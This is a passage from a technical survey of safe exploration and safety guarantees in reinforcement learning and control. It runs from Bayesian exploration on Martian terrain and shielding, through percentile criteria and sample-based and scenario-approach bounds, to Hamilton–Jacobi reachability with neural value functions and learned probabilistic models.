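The larger experiment simulated a rover on a real 2-by-1-kilometer area of Mars, divided into 5,000 squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. It started with orbital height measurements accurate to about a quarter of a meter and took better ones as it moved, though these were less precise at longer distances. The table shows how much the rover reduced the entropy of its height map (a measure of total uncertainty) in 15,000 steps, and the average planning time per step.

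| Safety level $\delta$ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it quickly got stuck in a crater. Among the constrained rovers, those allowed more risk learned more. A safety level of 1 was impossible because, under this belief, no slope was certain to be climbable. A rover that applied the 0.98 constraint to the mean dynamics, without the penalty, did as badly as the unconstrained rover, so the third counterexample matters in practice.

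These 2012 simulations used one piece of terrain and give one entropy figure for each setting. They don't show how often a rover with $\delta=0.70$ would be lost. The planning times are for a Python program of that period, and they would already have been short enough for a rover that needs many minutes to cross a 20-meter square.

### What the agent has to know beforehand

No method can explore safely without prior knowledge or help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two unlabeled actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover avoids this problem because it knows how heights determine which moves succeed. It is uncertain only about the heights, which it can see from a distance.

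*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) drops the assumption that the agent knows such a rule. The agent starts with a set of safe actions, among which it can move freely, and a list of analogies. Each analogy matches the outcomes of one state-action pair with those of another and bounds the $L_1$ distance between their probabilities. For example, an agent learning to walk a tightrope can practice on a low rope and apply what it learns to a high one. The agent takes a new action only after establishing that it can return safely to the initial set with probability 1.

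Their guarantee is also stronger than $\delta$-safety because, with high probability, the agent takes no dangerous action however long it runs. Roderick and colleagues point out that a fixed small risk at every step would make an accident certain in the long run. They also prove that the agent acts nearly as well as the best safe policy at all but a limited number of steps. That limit depends on the smallest nonzero transition probability, so learning may take very long when some outcomes are rare. The result also depends on correct analogies, so the proof no longer applies if the high rope sways in a way that the low one does not. The earlier method in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) also expands an initial safe set under unknown transitions, but only for systems without randomness.

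### Learning each state separately

Other methods keep a Bayesian belief but don't model how states are related. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) and *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) both give each state-action pair its own Dirichlet belief, so an agent that learns how slippery one square of a grid is can't use that to predict how slippery the next one is.

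Mitta and colleagues approximate the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ of the agent's belief about the risk of each action over the next few steps. For a confidence level $C$, an inequality due to Cantelli then gives

$$\Pr\Big[\text{risk}\le\mu+\sqrt{\tfrac{v\,C}{1-C}}\,\Big]\ge C .$$

The agent takes only actions for which this upper limit is acceptable. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest average risk. Because $\mu$ and $v$ are approximations, the limit is approximate too.

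The method's test environment was a slippery bridge in a grid of 400 squares, where every move had a 4% chance of going in a wrong direction. The agent looked two steps ahead. The table gives the average number of times it entered an unsafe state during training.

| Prior belief about slipping | Risk limit | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uninformative | 0.01 | 418 in 1,500 episodes |
| Uninformative | 0.33 | 54 in 500 |
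| Weakly informative, too pessimistic | 0.01 | 0.5 in 500 |
| Accurate and confident | 0.01 | 14 in 500 |
| Accurate and confident | 0.0033 | 1.1 in 500 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty for failure | none | 991 in 1,500 |

With the uninformative prior, the stricter limit led to more failures. Every action near the water looked too risky, so the agent fell back on the one that looked least risky. If its first choice happened to do no harm, that action then looked safest, so the agent kept repeating it and never tested the others. In one square next to the water, it stayed put until it slipped.

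The accurate prior led to more failures than the pessimistic one at the same limit. With the accurate prior, the agent correctly estimated that a square next to the water carried about a 1% risk of slipping in. The limit allowed that risk, so the agent went there regularly. With the pessimistic prior, the agent estimated the risk at about 6% and stayed away.

### Shields that change with the data

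*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The method estimates an interval for each probability from the data so far and computes a shield, a filter that blocks actions whose risk over the next $h$ steps is too high. The shield is recomputed as data come in. It can be robust, using the worst probabilities in the intervals, or optimistic, using the best.

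A robust shield can prevent its own improvement because it blocks untried actions as well as those known to be dangerous, and blocked actions produce no data. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield and act at random in 5% of steps, accepting some accidents during training. Even so, the robust shield did not always produce the safer final policy. In an aircraft simulation, it kept the agent on a familiar but mediocre route, though a safer one may have existed.

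Another of their tests shows how much the lookahead horizon matters. The agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that has a small risk at each of 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of its trips ended in an unsafe state, the same as with no shield. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent took the safe road and had no accidents. A returnability check has no fixed horizon, but it requires a model of the whole route back.

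Some recent work on returnability treats the transitions as known and only the location of the hazards as unknown. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) does this for deterministic systems, assuming a known limit on how fast safety can change from one place to the next. Processing each new measurement takes a constant amount of computation, however many came before. In experiments that included Martian terrain, the agent found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, without entering an unsafe one. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) allows random transitions and looks for return routes that still work after a random step takes the agent off course.

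### Asking for help

A mentor can take the place of prior knowledge. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent asks a mentor what to do when its situation is unlike any it has met before. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of steps at which it asks falls to zero. The proof covers infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes, but assumes that the agent can measure how similar two states are and that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones.

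For finite systems, Plaut and colleagues credit two earlier results from 2019, one by Kosoy and one by Maillard and coauthors. With finitely many states, the agent can eventually ask about every state, so it needs no measure of similarity between them. Kosoy's agent maintains a Bayesian posterior over a finite list of hypotheses and can eventually outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

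## Guarantees for most plausible dynamics: percentile criteria and sampled models

A percentile criterion is a compromise between the worst case and the average. It requires a policy to be safe enough under all but a small share of the dynamics, where the belief $b$ measures the share:

$$b\big(\{P:\ \sigma(\pi,P)\ge 1-\varepsilon\}\big)\;\ge\;1-\eta .$$

$\varepsilon$ limits the chance of an accident under any dynamics the guarantee covers, and $\eta$ limits the share of the belief the guarantee leaves out. With $\varepsilon=0.04$ and $\eta=0.01$, the engineers must be at least 99% sure that the true dynamics give the robot at most a 4% chance of an accident. They can also fix only $\eta$ and score each policy by the highest safety probability it reaches under at least $1-\eta$ of the belief.

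Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes, and we don't know how well its tires will grip the road. The steep route is short. Grip hardly matters on the flat route, but that route is so long that the robot runs other risks. The table gives each route's safety probability at each level of grip, with the belief in each level in brackets, followed by the three scores.

| Route | Good grip (90%) | Fair grip (9.5%) | Poor grip (0.5%) | Average | Percentile, $\eta=0.01$ | Worst case |
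| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steep | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.985 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Riverside | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.965 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Flat | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.929 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The steep route has the best average score, the riverside route the best percentile score, and the flat route the best worst-case score. Poor grip doesn't affect the percentile scores because its 0.5% probability fits within the 1% that $\eta$ allows. This probability comes from a doubtful prior, and a small change in it can change the decision. If it were 1.1%, the percentile scores would drop to the worst-case scores and the robot would take the flat route.

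The riverside route's percentile score would stay at 0.96 even if the robot had no chance of surviving poor grip. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists this insensitivity to the tail among the criterion's major shortcomings.

Averaged over the belief, a policy that meets the criterion still fails on its next run with probability at most $\varepsilon+\eta$. Conversely, if a policy's average failure probability is $f$, then the dynamics under which its failure probability exceeds $\varepsilon$ have total probability at most $f/\varepsilon$ under the belief.

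### Finding the best policy

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied the percentile criterion with expected discounted reward instead of safety. They proved that finding the policy with the best percentile score is NP-hard for general beliefs about the dynamics. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey Mannor co-wrote, covers this result and the easier cases.

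The problem remains hard even if a policy may be unsafe under a few percent of the dynamics. If every clause has the same weight in the control problem that encodes a 3-SAT formula with one kernel per clause, a stationary policy that is certain to be safe under 95% of the kernels corresponds to an assignment that satisfies 95% of the clauses. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. An algorithm that decided whether such a policy exists could distinguish them, so this decision problem is also NP-hard.

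Delage and Mannor's approximation for Dirichlet beliefs takes a policy's reward under the mean dynamics and adds a correction for the covariances of the transition probabilities. The policy that maximizes this quantity comes within a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt{\eta N^*}$ of the best percentile score, where $N^*$ is the number of observations of the least-observed state-action pair. With $\eta=0.01$, this term falls to 0.1 only when every pair has at least 10,000 observations. The approximation works best with this much data, but the belief is then so concentrated that the average and the percentile should nearly agree. The maximization also isn't convex, though global search methods found useful policies in practice.

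They also solved a case with known dynamics and unknown rewards. A policy's expected reward is then a sum of the unknown rewards, weighted by the expected discounted numbers of visits. If the belief about the rewards is Gaussian, the belief about this sum is Gaussian too, and its 1% point is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. Maximizing this point is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle efficiently. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) points out that the method needs the exact distribution of the rewards. The method is also of little use for safety under unknown dynamics, because the numbers of visits are then unknown too.

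*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) approximates the criterion with rectangular uncertainty sets. If a set contains at least $1-\eta$ of the belief, a policy's worst case over the set is a lower bound on its percentile score. But rectangular sets make this bound too cautious, as they do elsewhere. With a uniform belief about the wind, the two bridges with an island between them have a percentile score of 0.90 at $\eta=0.01$, but a rectangular set containing 99% of the belief gives a lower bound of only about 0.81. For a finite list of models, mixed-integer programming can find an exact optimum, but Steimle et al. (2021) note in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* that it had worked only for small MDPs.

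Chen and Bowling, whose work the survey describes, changed the criterion instead. They draw $N$ systems from the belief and score a policy by its average performance over the $k$ systems in which it does worst. With $k=10$ and $N=1{,}000$, this roughly averages over the worst 1% of the belief, so a policy can't improve its score by doing worse in that 1% to do better elsewhere. Their algorithm approximates the best policy in polynomial time if the horizon is fixed. Its running time grows exponentially with the horizon because the best policy may depend on the whole history.

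Their general condition for tractability is that a criterion never gives a better percentile more weight than a worse one. The plain average, the worst case and the average over the worst 1% all satisfy it. The percentile criterion doesn't, because it puts all its weight on the 1% point and none on worse outcomes. Ignoring those outcomes is therefore a drawback for computation as well as for safety.

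### Testing one policy on 688 systems

Checking a given policy is much easier. We draw $N$ systems independently from the belief, calculate the policy's safety probability in each, and report the lowest value, $\hat\lambda$. The policy may be less safe than this in some systems outside the sample, so we need to bound the total probability of those systems under the belief.

Rank all the possible systems from the least safe for this policy to the safest, and mark off the worst ones until they hold a share $\eta$ of the belief. If any draw lands in the marked region, at most $\eta$ of the belief lies on systems with a safety probability below $\hat\lambda$. The test can mislead only if every draw misses the region, and a single draw misses it with probability $1-\eta$. Therefore

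$$\Pr\Big[\,b\big(\{P:\sigma(\pi,P)<\hat\lambda\}\big)>\eta\,\Big]\;\le\;(1-\eta)^N .$$

For $\eta=0.01$ and $N=688$, the right-hand side is 0.00099. With 99.9% confidence, at most 1% of the belief's mass lies on systems worse than the worst of the 688. A reported value of 0.96 involves three probabilities: an accident probability of up to 4% in the systems that the guarantee covers, up to 1% of the belief on systems it doesn't cover, and a 0.1% chance that the draws were unrepresentative.

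The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the size of the system, just as when simulating an average. The method can also handle shared uncertainty, because every draw is a complete kernel. Halving $\eta$ roughly doubles the number of draws, while making an unrepresentative sample ten times less likely adds only about 229 draws.

The backward recursion gives the exact safety probability for each sampled system if the system is small enough. Larger systems each need a separate estimate from simulation. By Hoeffding's inequality, keeping all 688 estimates within 0.01 of the truth with 99.9% confidence takes about 71,000 runs per system, or 49 million in total, compared with 38,000 for estimating an average.

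The test is often stricter than the criterion. Poor grip has only 0.5% of the belief, but at least one of 688 draws will have poor grip about 97% of the time, and the test then gives 0.20 for the riverside route instead of 0.96. An engineer can correct this by drawing more systems and discarding the worst. With 10,000 draws, the engineer can discard the 70 worst and keep the same guarantee, because a region with 1% of the belief receives 70 draws or fewer less than 0.1% of the time. Poor grip would come up about 50 times, so the test would almost always give 0.96.

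### How a rare danger escapes

Suppose the belief assigns probability 0.1% to a hidden fault in the robot's brakes that makes an accident certain on the riverside route. All 688 draws would miss the fault in about half of such tests, since $0.999^{688}\approx0.50$. The guarantee is still correct because it leaves out up to 1% of the belief, and the fault accounts for only 0.1%.

The fault adds at most 0.001 to a single robot's chance of an accident, but it could destroy a whole fleet that uses the same brakes.

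It takes 6,905 draws to be 99.9% confident of drawing the fault at least once. An engineer who has already thought of the fault can add it to the list by hand. But no number of draws from the belief will include a danger that has zero probability under that belief.

### Choosing the policy on the same samples

The bound $(1-\eta)^N$ assumes that the policy was fixed before the draws. For example, suppose a robot must drive over 5,000 of the 100,000 squares in a field, and one square, equally likely to be any of them, hides a mine. Any route fails in 5% of the possible systems, and if the route was chosen beforehand, 688 draws would almost certainly include a system in which it fails. But if a computer chooses the route after seeing the draws, it can avoid all the sampled mine locations, and the route will pass every test while still failing in 5% of the possible systems.

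The simplest remedy is to test the final policy on 688 fresh draws. This is easy when a computer samples the draws from a belief distribution, but it can be expensive when each draw requires measuring a real system.

For a finite number $K$ of candidate policies, one can instead add up the chances of being misled about each, which total at most $K(1-\eta)^N$. For the $2^{100}$ stationary deterministic policies of an MDP with 100 states and two actions, about 7,600 draws bring this total below 0.001 at $\eta=0.01$. The guarantee then holds for whichever policy the computer picks, but finding the best stationary policy for a list of known kernels is still NP-hard.

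### The scenario approach

When the choice involves continuous quantities, there are infinitely many candidates and the sum is useless. The scenario approach handles this case for convex problems. Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems*, give its standard form. One chooses a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers by solving

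$$\min_z\; c^{\top}z\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(z,\omega_i)\le0\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,N,$$

where $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_N$ are independent samples of whatever is uncertain. The function $g$ must be convex in $z$ for each fixed $\omega$, which implies that if two choices satisfy a constraint, every mixture of them does too. The set of choices that satisfy all the constraints must have an interior, and the optimal choice $z^*$ must be unique. Let $V(z^*)$ be the probability that $z^*$ violates the constraint for a new sample. Then

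$$\Pr\big[V(z^*)>\eta\big]\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\eta^i(1-\eta)^{N-i}.$$

The number of variables matters because at most $d$ of the samples determine the solution. In two dimensions, for example, the lowest point of a region with straight sides is usually a corner where two sides meet, and removing any other side doesn't move it. The solution was not fitted to the remaining samples, so they act as a test of it.

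With $d=1$ the sum reduces to $(1-\eta)^N$. This is the case of a fixed policy, where the only number left to choose is the guaranteed safety probability and the worst sample determines it. More variables require more samples:

| Variables $d$ | Samples needed for $\eta=0.01$ and 99.9% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 688 |
| 2 | 920 |
| 10 | about 2,260 |
| 100 | about 13,400 |

Policies often fail the convexity condition. Suppose a robot passes through the same state twice and is safe only if it takes the same action both times. If it goes left with probability $q$ on each visit, it is safe with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. This equals 1 for $q=0$ and $q=1$ but 1/2 for $q=1/2$, so mixing two acceptable policies can produce an unacceptable one.

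The condition does hold if the robot picks one of $k$ fixed policies at random at the start and keeps to it. Its safety probability in each system is then a weighted average of the $k$ policies' safety probabilities. The variables are the $k-1$ free weights and the guaranteed level, so $d=k$. For the two side-by-side bridges, 920 sampled winds are enough, and the program's solution is a fair coin flip with a guarantee of 0.95. Randomizing over all $2^{100}$ deterministic policies would also give a convex problem, but it would require an impractically large number of samples.

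### Sampled parameters and sampled disturbances

*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) applies the scenario approach to MDPs whose transition probabilities depend on parameters such as the wind. The method seeks the policy that performs best in the worst of the sampled systems, then bounds the probability that it does worse than that in a new system. It assumes nothing about how the parameters affect the transition probabilities, and their distribution can be unknown as long as one can draw independent samples from it.

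They compare several ways of computing such a policy. One finds the lowest and highest value of each transition probability among the samples and treats the probabilities as independent. This is a rectangular calculation and is usually too cautious. Another treats the problem as a game in which the controller uses a lottery over deterministic policies, which requires a table with one row for each deterministic policy. Their own algorithm avoids the table by adjusting a randomized stationary policy step by step, using the gradient of the policy's score in the worst sample. They leave a theoretical analysis of the algorithm's convergence to future work.

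Rickard and colleagues also avoid policies with unlimited memory because these tend to do worse on new systems, even though they can score best on the sampled ones. Their guarantee relies on a 2022 result by Garatti and Campi, which replaces the number of variables with the number of samples that determine the solution.

If the samples are measurements from different days instead of draws from a belief, the guarantee needs no prior. It then covers a share of future days, provided that they resemble the measured days.

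Mathiesen and colleagues use measured samples in this way for a system with known dynamics and additive noise of unknown distribution. They use the samples to construct a barrier function, which is a function of the state that bounds the probability of leaving the safe region within a given number of steps. The number of samples needed for a confidence of $1-\delta$ grows with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. In an earlier method, it grew in proportion to $1/\delta$, so going from 99% to 99.99% confidence required a hundred times as many samples.

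Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, give a safety guarantee with no time limit. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which means the guarantee has separate levels for accuracy and confidence. They assume known, continuous dynamics and independent disturbances from an unknown distribution. Engineers must know the bounded set of values the disturbance can take, and every part of that set must have positive probability.

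A finite sample alone cannot guarantee that a system will stay safe forever, because a disturbance too rare to appear in the sample will still occur eventually. Suppose a system's next position is half its current position plus a gust between −1 and 1. If the safe region runs from −2 to 2, no gust can push the system out. But if it runs only from −1.9 to 1.9, six gusts in a row in the same direction, all close to full strength, will push the system out from any starting point. However rare such a run is, it will eventually happen, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero.

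Wu and colleagues prove that this holds in general under their assumptions. The system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, a set that no allowed disturbance can make the system leave. Their method first looks for such a set with a worst-case calculation, which requires no samples. It then uses samples to certify starting states from which the system is likely to reach the set within a fixed time without an accident. With confidence at least $1-\delta$, if the procedure accepts a certificate, the system stays safe forever from those states with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

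### Sampled dynamics during learning

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to keep an agent safe while it learns. The agent acts in episodes of $T$ steps, and the next state is an unknown function $f^*$ of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise. In every episode, the expected total cost must stay below a limit. If the only cost is 1 the first time the agent enters an unsafe state, this is a limit on the probability of failure.

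Checking a policy against every function consistent with the data is an intractable worst-case problem. The method instead draws $M$ functions from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, and requires the policy to stay below a stricter limit under all of them.

The resulting guarantee concerns the true system, not a share of the belief. It holds if at least one sampled function is within a distance $\zeta$ of $f^*$ everywhere. If a single draw is that close with probability at least $p$, all $M$ draws fail to be with probability at most $(1-p)^M$, so for confidence $1-\delta$ it is enough that

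$$M\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)},\qquad p=\exp\!\Big(-d_x\big(\tfrac12B^2+\phi(\zeta)\big)\Big).$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables and $B$ is a known bound on how far $f^*$ departs from the prior model. The term $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks, because a random function is less likely to stay within a narrower band. With $B=2$ and $\phi(\zeta)=5$, reaching 99.9% confidence requires about 8 million sampled functions for two state variables and about $10^{13}$ for four.

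To allow for the remaining gap between the closest sample and $f^*$, the method lowers the cost limit by

$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, lowering the limit by 10 allows a $\zeta$ of only 0.00005. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large, and report that far fewer gave safe policies in practice.

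As data arrive, the method clips each sampled function to the range that the data still allow. This can't move the closest sample further from $f^*$ as long as $f^*$ lies within that range. The method also requires each policy to pass through states and actions that the agent is still uncertain about. When no policy can do this and stay within the cost limits, learning ends.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the agent meets the original cost limit in every episode and stops after finitely many episodes. The final policy is then nearly as good as any policy the agent could have reached from its initial safe policies through gradual, safe changes. The proof requires at least one policy that is safe under every function the prior model allows.

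They tested the method on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, with five runs of each. The agent stayed within the cost limit at every iteration and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the mean dynamics exceeded the limit in both tasks.

They also ran the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tires, making 60 control decisions a second. An ensemble of neural networks replaced the Gaussian process that the safety theorem assumes, so the theorem doesn't cover this experiment. The car started with a policy learned from recorded drives. In three runs it improved on that policy and stayed safe throughout, while a version that used only the ensemble's mean estimate had higher collision costs during training.

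## Continuous systems: reachability games and learned probabilistic models

Most of the systems discussed so far have a short list of states, but the position and speed of a car or a drone vary continuously, so engineers describe the dynamics with equations instead of a table of transition probabilities. They still have to choose between guarding against the worst case and averaging over a belief about the dynamics.

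### A game between controller and disturbance

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the standard worst-case method for continuous systems. The dynamics have the form $\dot x=f(x,u,d)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ the control and $d$ a disturbance that can take any value within known bounds. Engineers also choose a function $g(x)$ that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The controller tries to keep $g$ high, while an imaginary opponent picks the disturbance to make it low. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, write the value of this game with time $\tau$ remaining as

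$$V(\tau,x)=\sup_{u(\cdot)}\inf_{d(\cdot)}\;\min_{0\le s\le\tau} g(x(s)).$$

If $g$ is a distance, $V$ is the smallest clearance that the controller can guarantee. States with $V\le0$ form the backward reachable tube, from which the opponent can force a failure. All other states make up the safe set.

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall at 2 m/s. It can brake at up to 2 m/s², but wind can accelerate it towards the wall at up to 1 m/s². In the worst case the cart slows down by only 1 m/s every second, so it needs 2 seconds and 2 meters to stop. If it starts 3 meters away, it can always stop at least 1 meter from the wall. In general, for a distance $p$ and a speed $v$ towards the wall, the guaranteed clearance is $V=p-v^2/2$ if there is enough time to stop.

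Larger systems rarely have such a formula. Engineers instead compute $V$ from the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation,

$$\max\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial\tau}-H(x,\nabla V),\;V-g(x)\Big\}=0,\qquad V(0,x)=g(x),$$

$$H(x,\nabla V)=\max_u\min_d\;\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d).$$

$H$ is the rate at which the system's motion changes $V$ when both sides play as well as they can. The first term in the braces keeps the value consistent from one moment to the next, and the second stops it from exceeding the current clearance. The computation starts from $V=g$ at $\tau=0$ and works backwards, as with the robust Bellman equation. The control that attains the maximum is the safest one, which for the cart is full braking.

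This method scores a controller by its worst possible run, so its guarantee is not probabilistic. Every route at the river would have scored 0 under this criterion, but it is useful here because the bounds on the disturbance exclude the most extreme runs.

The opponent can change $d$ over time, so the computed safe set may be smaller than necessary if the unknown is a constant, such as the cart's load. Adding the load to the state as a constant does not solve this, because the computed control would then depend on the load as if the controller could measure it. Treating the load as a state gives an upper bound on what a controller can guarantee, and treating it as a changing disturbance gives a lower bound.

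### Random outcomes and an adversary

Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, add chance to the game. Time advances in steps, and the controller's action $a$ and the adversary's input $d$ together determine the probabilities of the next state. The controller maximizes the reach-avoid probability, which is the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, under the worst adversary. If the task is only to stay safe, the value of a safe state $x$ at step $k$ is

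$$V_k(x)=\sup_a\inf_d\int V_{k+1}(y)\,P(dy\mid x,a,d).$$

They prove that a recursion of this kind gives the exact max-min probability if the transition probabilities change continuously with $a$ and $d$. The recursion works because the adversary chooses $d$ separately at every state and step, which makes the uncertainty rectangular.

The tutorial example is a system with two modes. From position $v$, the system moves to $2v+a+d+\eta$ in one mode and $\tfrac12v+a+d+\eta$ in the other. The controller chooses $a$ and the adversary chooses $d$, both between −1 and 1, and $\eta$ is uniform noise on the same range. Suppose positions from −1.5 to 1.5 are safe, one step remains and $v=1$. In the halving mode, the controller can use $a=-0.5$ to bring the position to 0 before the adversary and noise act. The adversary then pushes it by 1 in either direction, and the system stays safe with probability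 0.75. In the doubling mode, even $a=-1$ only brings the position to 1. The adversary then pushes it to 2, and the probability of staying safe is 0.25.

The adversary in this game sees the controller's action before responding. The controller therefore never needs to randomize, because the adversary would see the outcome of any coin toss. Ding and colleagues accept that this order makes the guarantee more conservative, as it would in the example of the two side-by-side bridges.

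### Growth with dimension

The traditional way to solve these equations is to compute the value at every point of a grid. The table is based on a grid with 100 points per state variable and 8 bytes of memory per point.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $10^4$ | 80 kilobytes |
| 3 | $10^6$ | 8 megabytes |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | 8 terabytes |
| 13 | $10^{26}$ | $8\times10^{14}$ terabytes |

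Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five variables. Better hardware doesn't raise it much, because a thousand times more memory allows only one more variable at this resolution.

This growth is a different difficulty from NP-hardness. With rectangular uncertainty, the robust recursion takes time polynomial in the number of states, including on a grid, but the grid for a six-variable system has $10^{12}$ states even though the system's equations may fit on a page. With shared uncertainty, finding the worst case is hard even with few states, as with the chemical containers. A system can have both difficulties, and a method that removes one may not help with the other.

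Another difference is that the table describes the growth in computation for one method, whereas an NP-hardness result applies to all methods. Other methods can avoid this growth for some systems. Chen and Tomlin reconstruct the exact solution for a system that splits into parts that don't affect one another. If ten variables form five independent pairs, five grids of $10^4$ points can replace one grid of $10^{20}$.

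### Neural value functions

A neural network can represent $V$ without a grid. DeepReach, on which much of this work builds, trains a network to bring the left-hand side of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation close to zero at sampled states and times. By late 2026, neural methods had handled systems far too large for grids. Givens and colleagues tested theirs on a quadrotor with 13 state variables, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, tested theirs on systems with up to 40. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) also reports experiments on real robots.

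A trained network loses the guarantee because it satisfies the equation only approximately. The residual is the amount by which it misses at a point. A positive residual pushes the learned value up, so the network may label an unsafe state as safe, while a negative one only enlarges the set it labels unsafe. DeepReach penalizes both equally, and Givens and colleagues point out that dangerous mistakes can therefore be as common as false alarms.

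To fix this, they train the network towards a residual of $-\varepsilon$ instead of zero. They prove that the exact solution of this shifted equation lies between $V-\varepsilon\tau$ and $V$. This solution never labels an unsafe state as safe, and with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and two seconds remaining, it understates the cart's clearance by at most 0.1 meters. The margin also covers errors in the dynamics that change $H$ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every point.

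But the network also only approximates the shifted solution. If its residual is at most $\delta$ at every state and time up to the horizon $T$, treating every state with a learned value up to $\delta T$ as unsafe restores the guarantee. This requires knowing $\delta$ for the whole state space, and a finite number of test points gives only a probabilistic estimate of it. In tests on four systems, the method misclassified fewer unsafe states and led to fewer collisions than DeepReach and a second neural method.

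Lee and colleagues divide time into slices of length $\Delta t$ and solve a separate problem in each, using a look-ahead step $\Delta s$. They prove that the exact scheme converges to $V$ as both steps shrink. A general theorem then limits the damage from the network's errors within a slice. If each update is within $e$ of the correct one and the policy is the best for the learned values, the policy's value is eventually within

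$$\frac{2\beta e}{(1-\beta)^2},\qquad \beta=\frac{\Delta t}{\Delta s+\Delta t},$$

of the best possible. With equal steps, an error of 0.01 can grow to 0.04. If the look-ahead step is nine times shorter than the slice, the limit is 1.8. A finer look-ahead therefore makes the exact scheme more accurate but weakens the protection against network errors. Engineers would also need to know $e$ for the whole state space.

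Formal verification can recover a guarantee for some networks. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a procedure that searches for states where the network violates the safety conditions, retrains the network on them, and periodically tries to prove that no violations remain. The proof step uses mixed-integer programming, which is NP-hard in general. The procedure also learns its model of the dynamics from sampled data, so a completed proof applies only to that model, which may differ from the real system.

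### Predicting several steps with a learned model

If $f$ is unknown, engineers can learn a probability distribution over it from data. The usual choice for small systems is a Gaussian process, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated, so measuring $f$ at one state can also reduce uncertainty about its values at similar states. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 everywhere before engineers measure $f$ exactly at one state. The measurement reduces the standard deviation to $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}\approx0.44$ at a state whose value has a correlation of 0.9 with the measured one, but only to 0.87 at a state where the correlation is 0.5.

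A prediction one step ahead is Gaussian, but predictions further ahead generally aren't, because the input to the second step is itself uncertain and depends on the same unknown function. Suppose a vehicle starts 1 meter from the center of its lane, and each step multiplies this distance by the same unknown constant $w$. The belief about $w$ is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. After ten steps the distance is $w^{10}$, which has a median of 1 and a mean of about 1.52, and exceeds 2 meters with probability 0.24. Drawing a new $w$ at every step would give a probability of only about 0.01, because high and low draws tend to cancel out. Methods that summarize each step by a Gaussian and treat the model's errors at different steps as independent make the same mistake.

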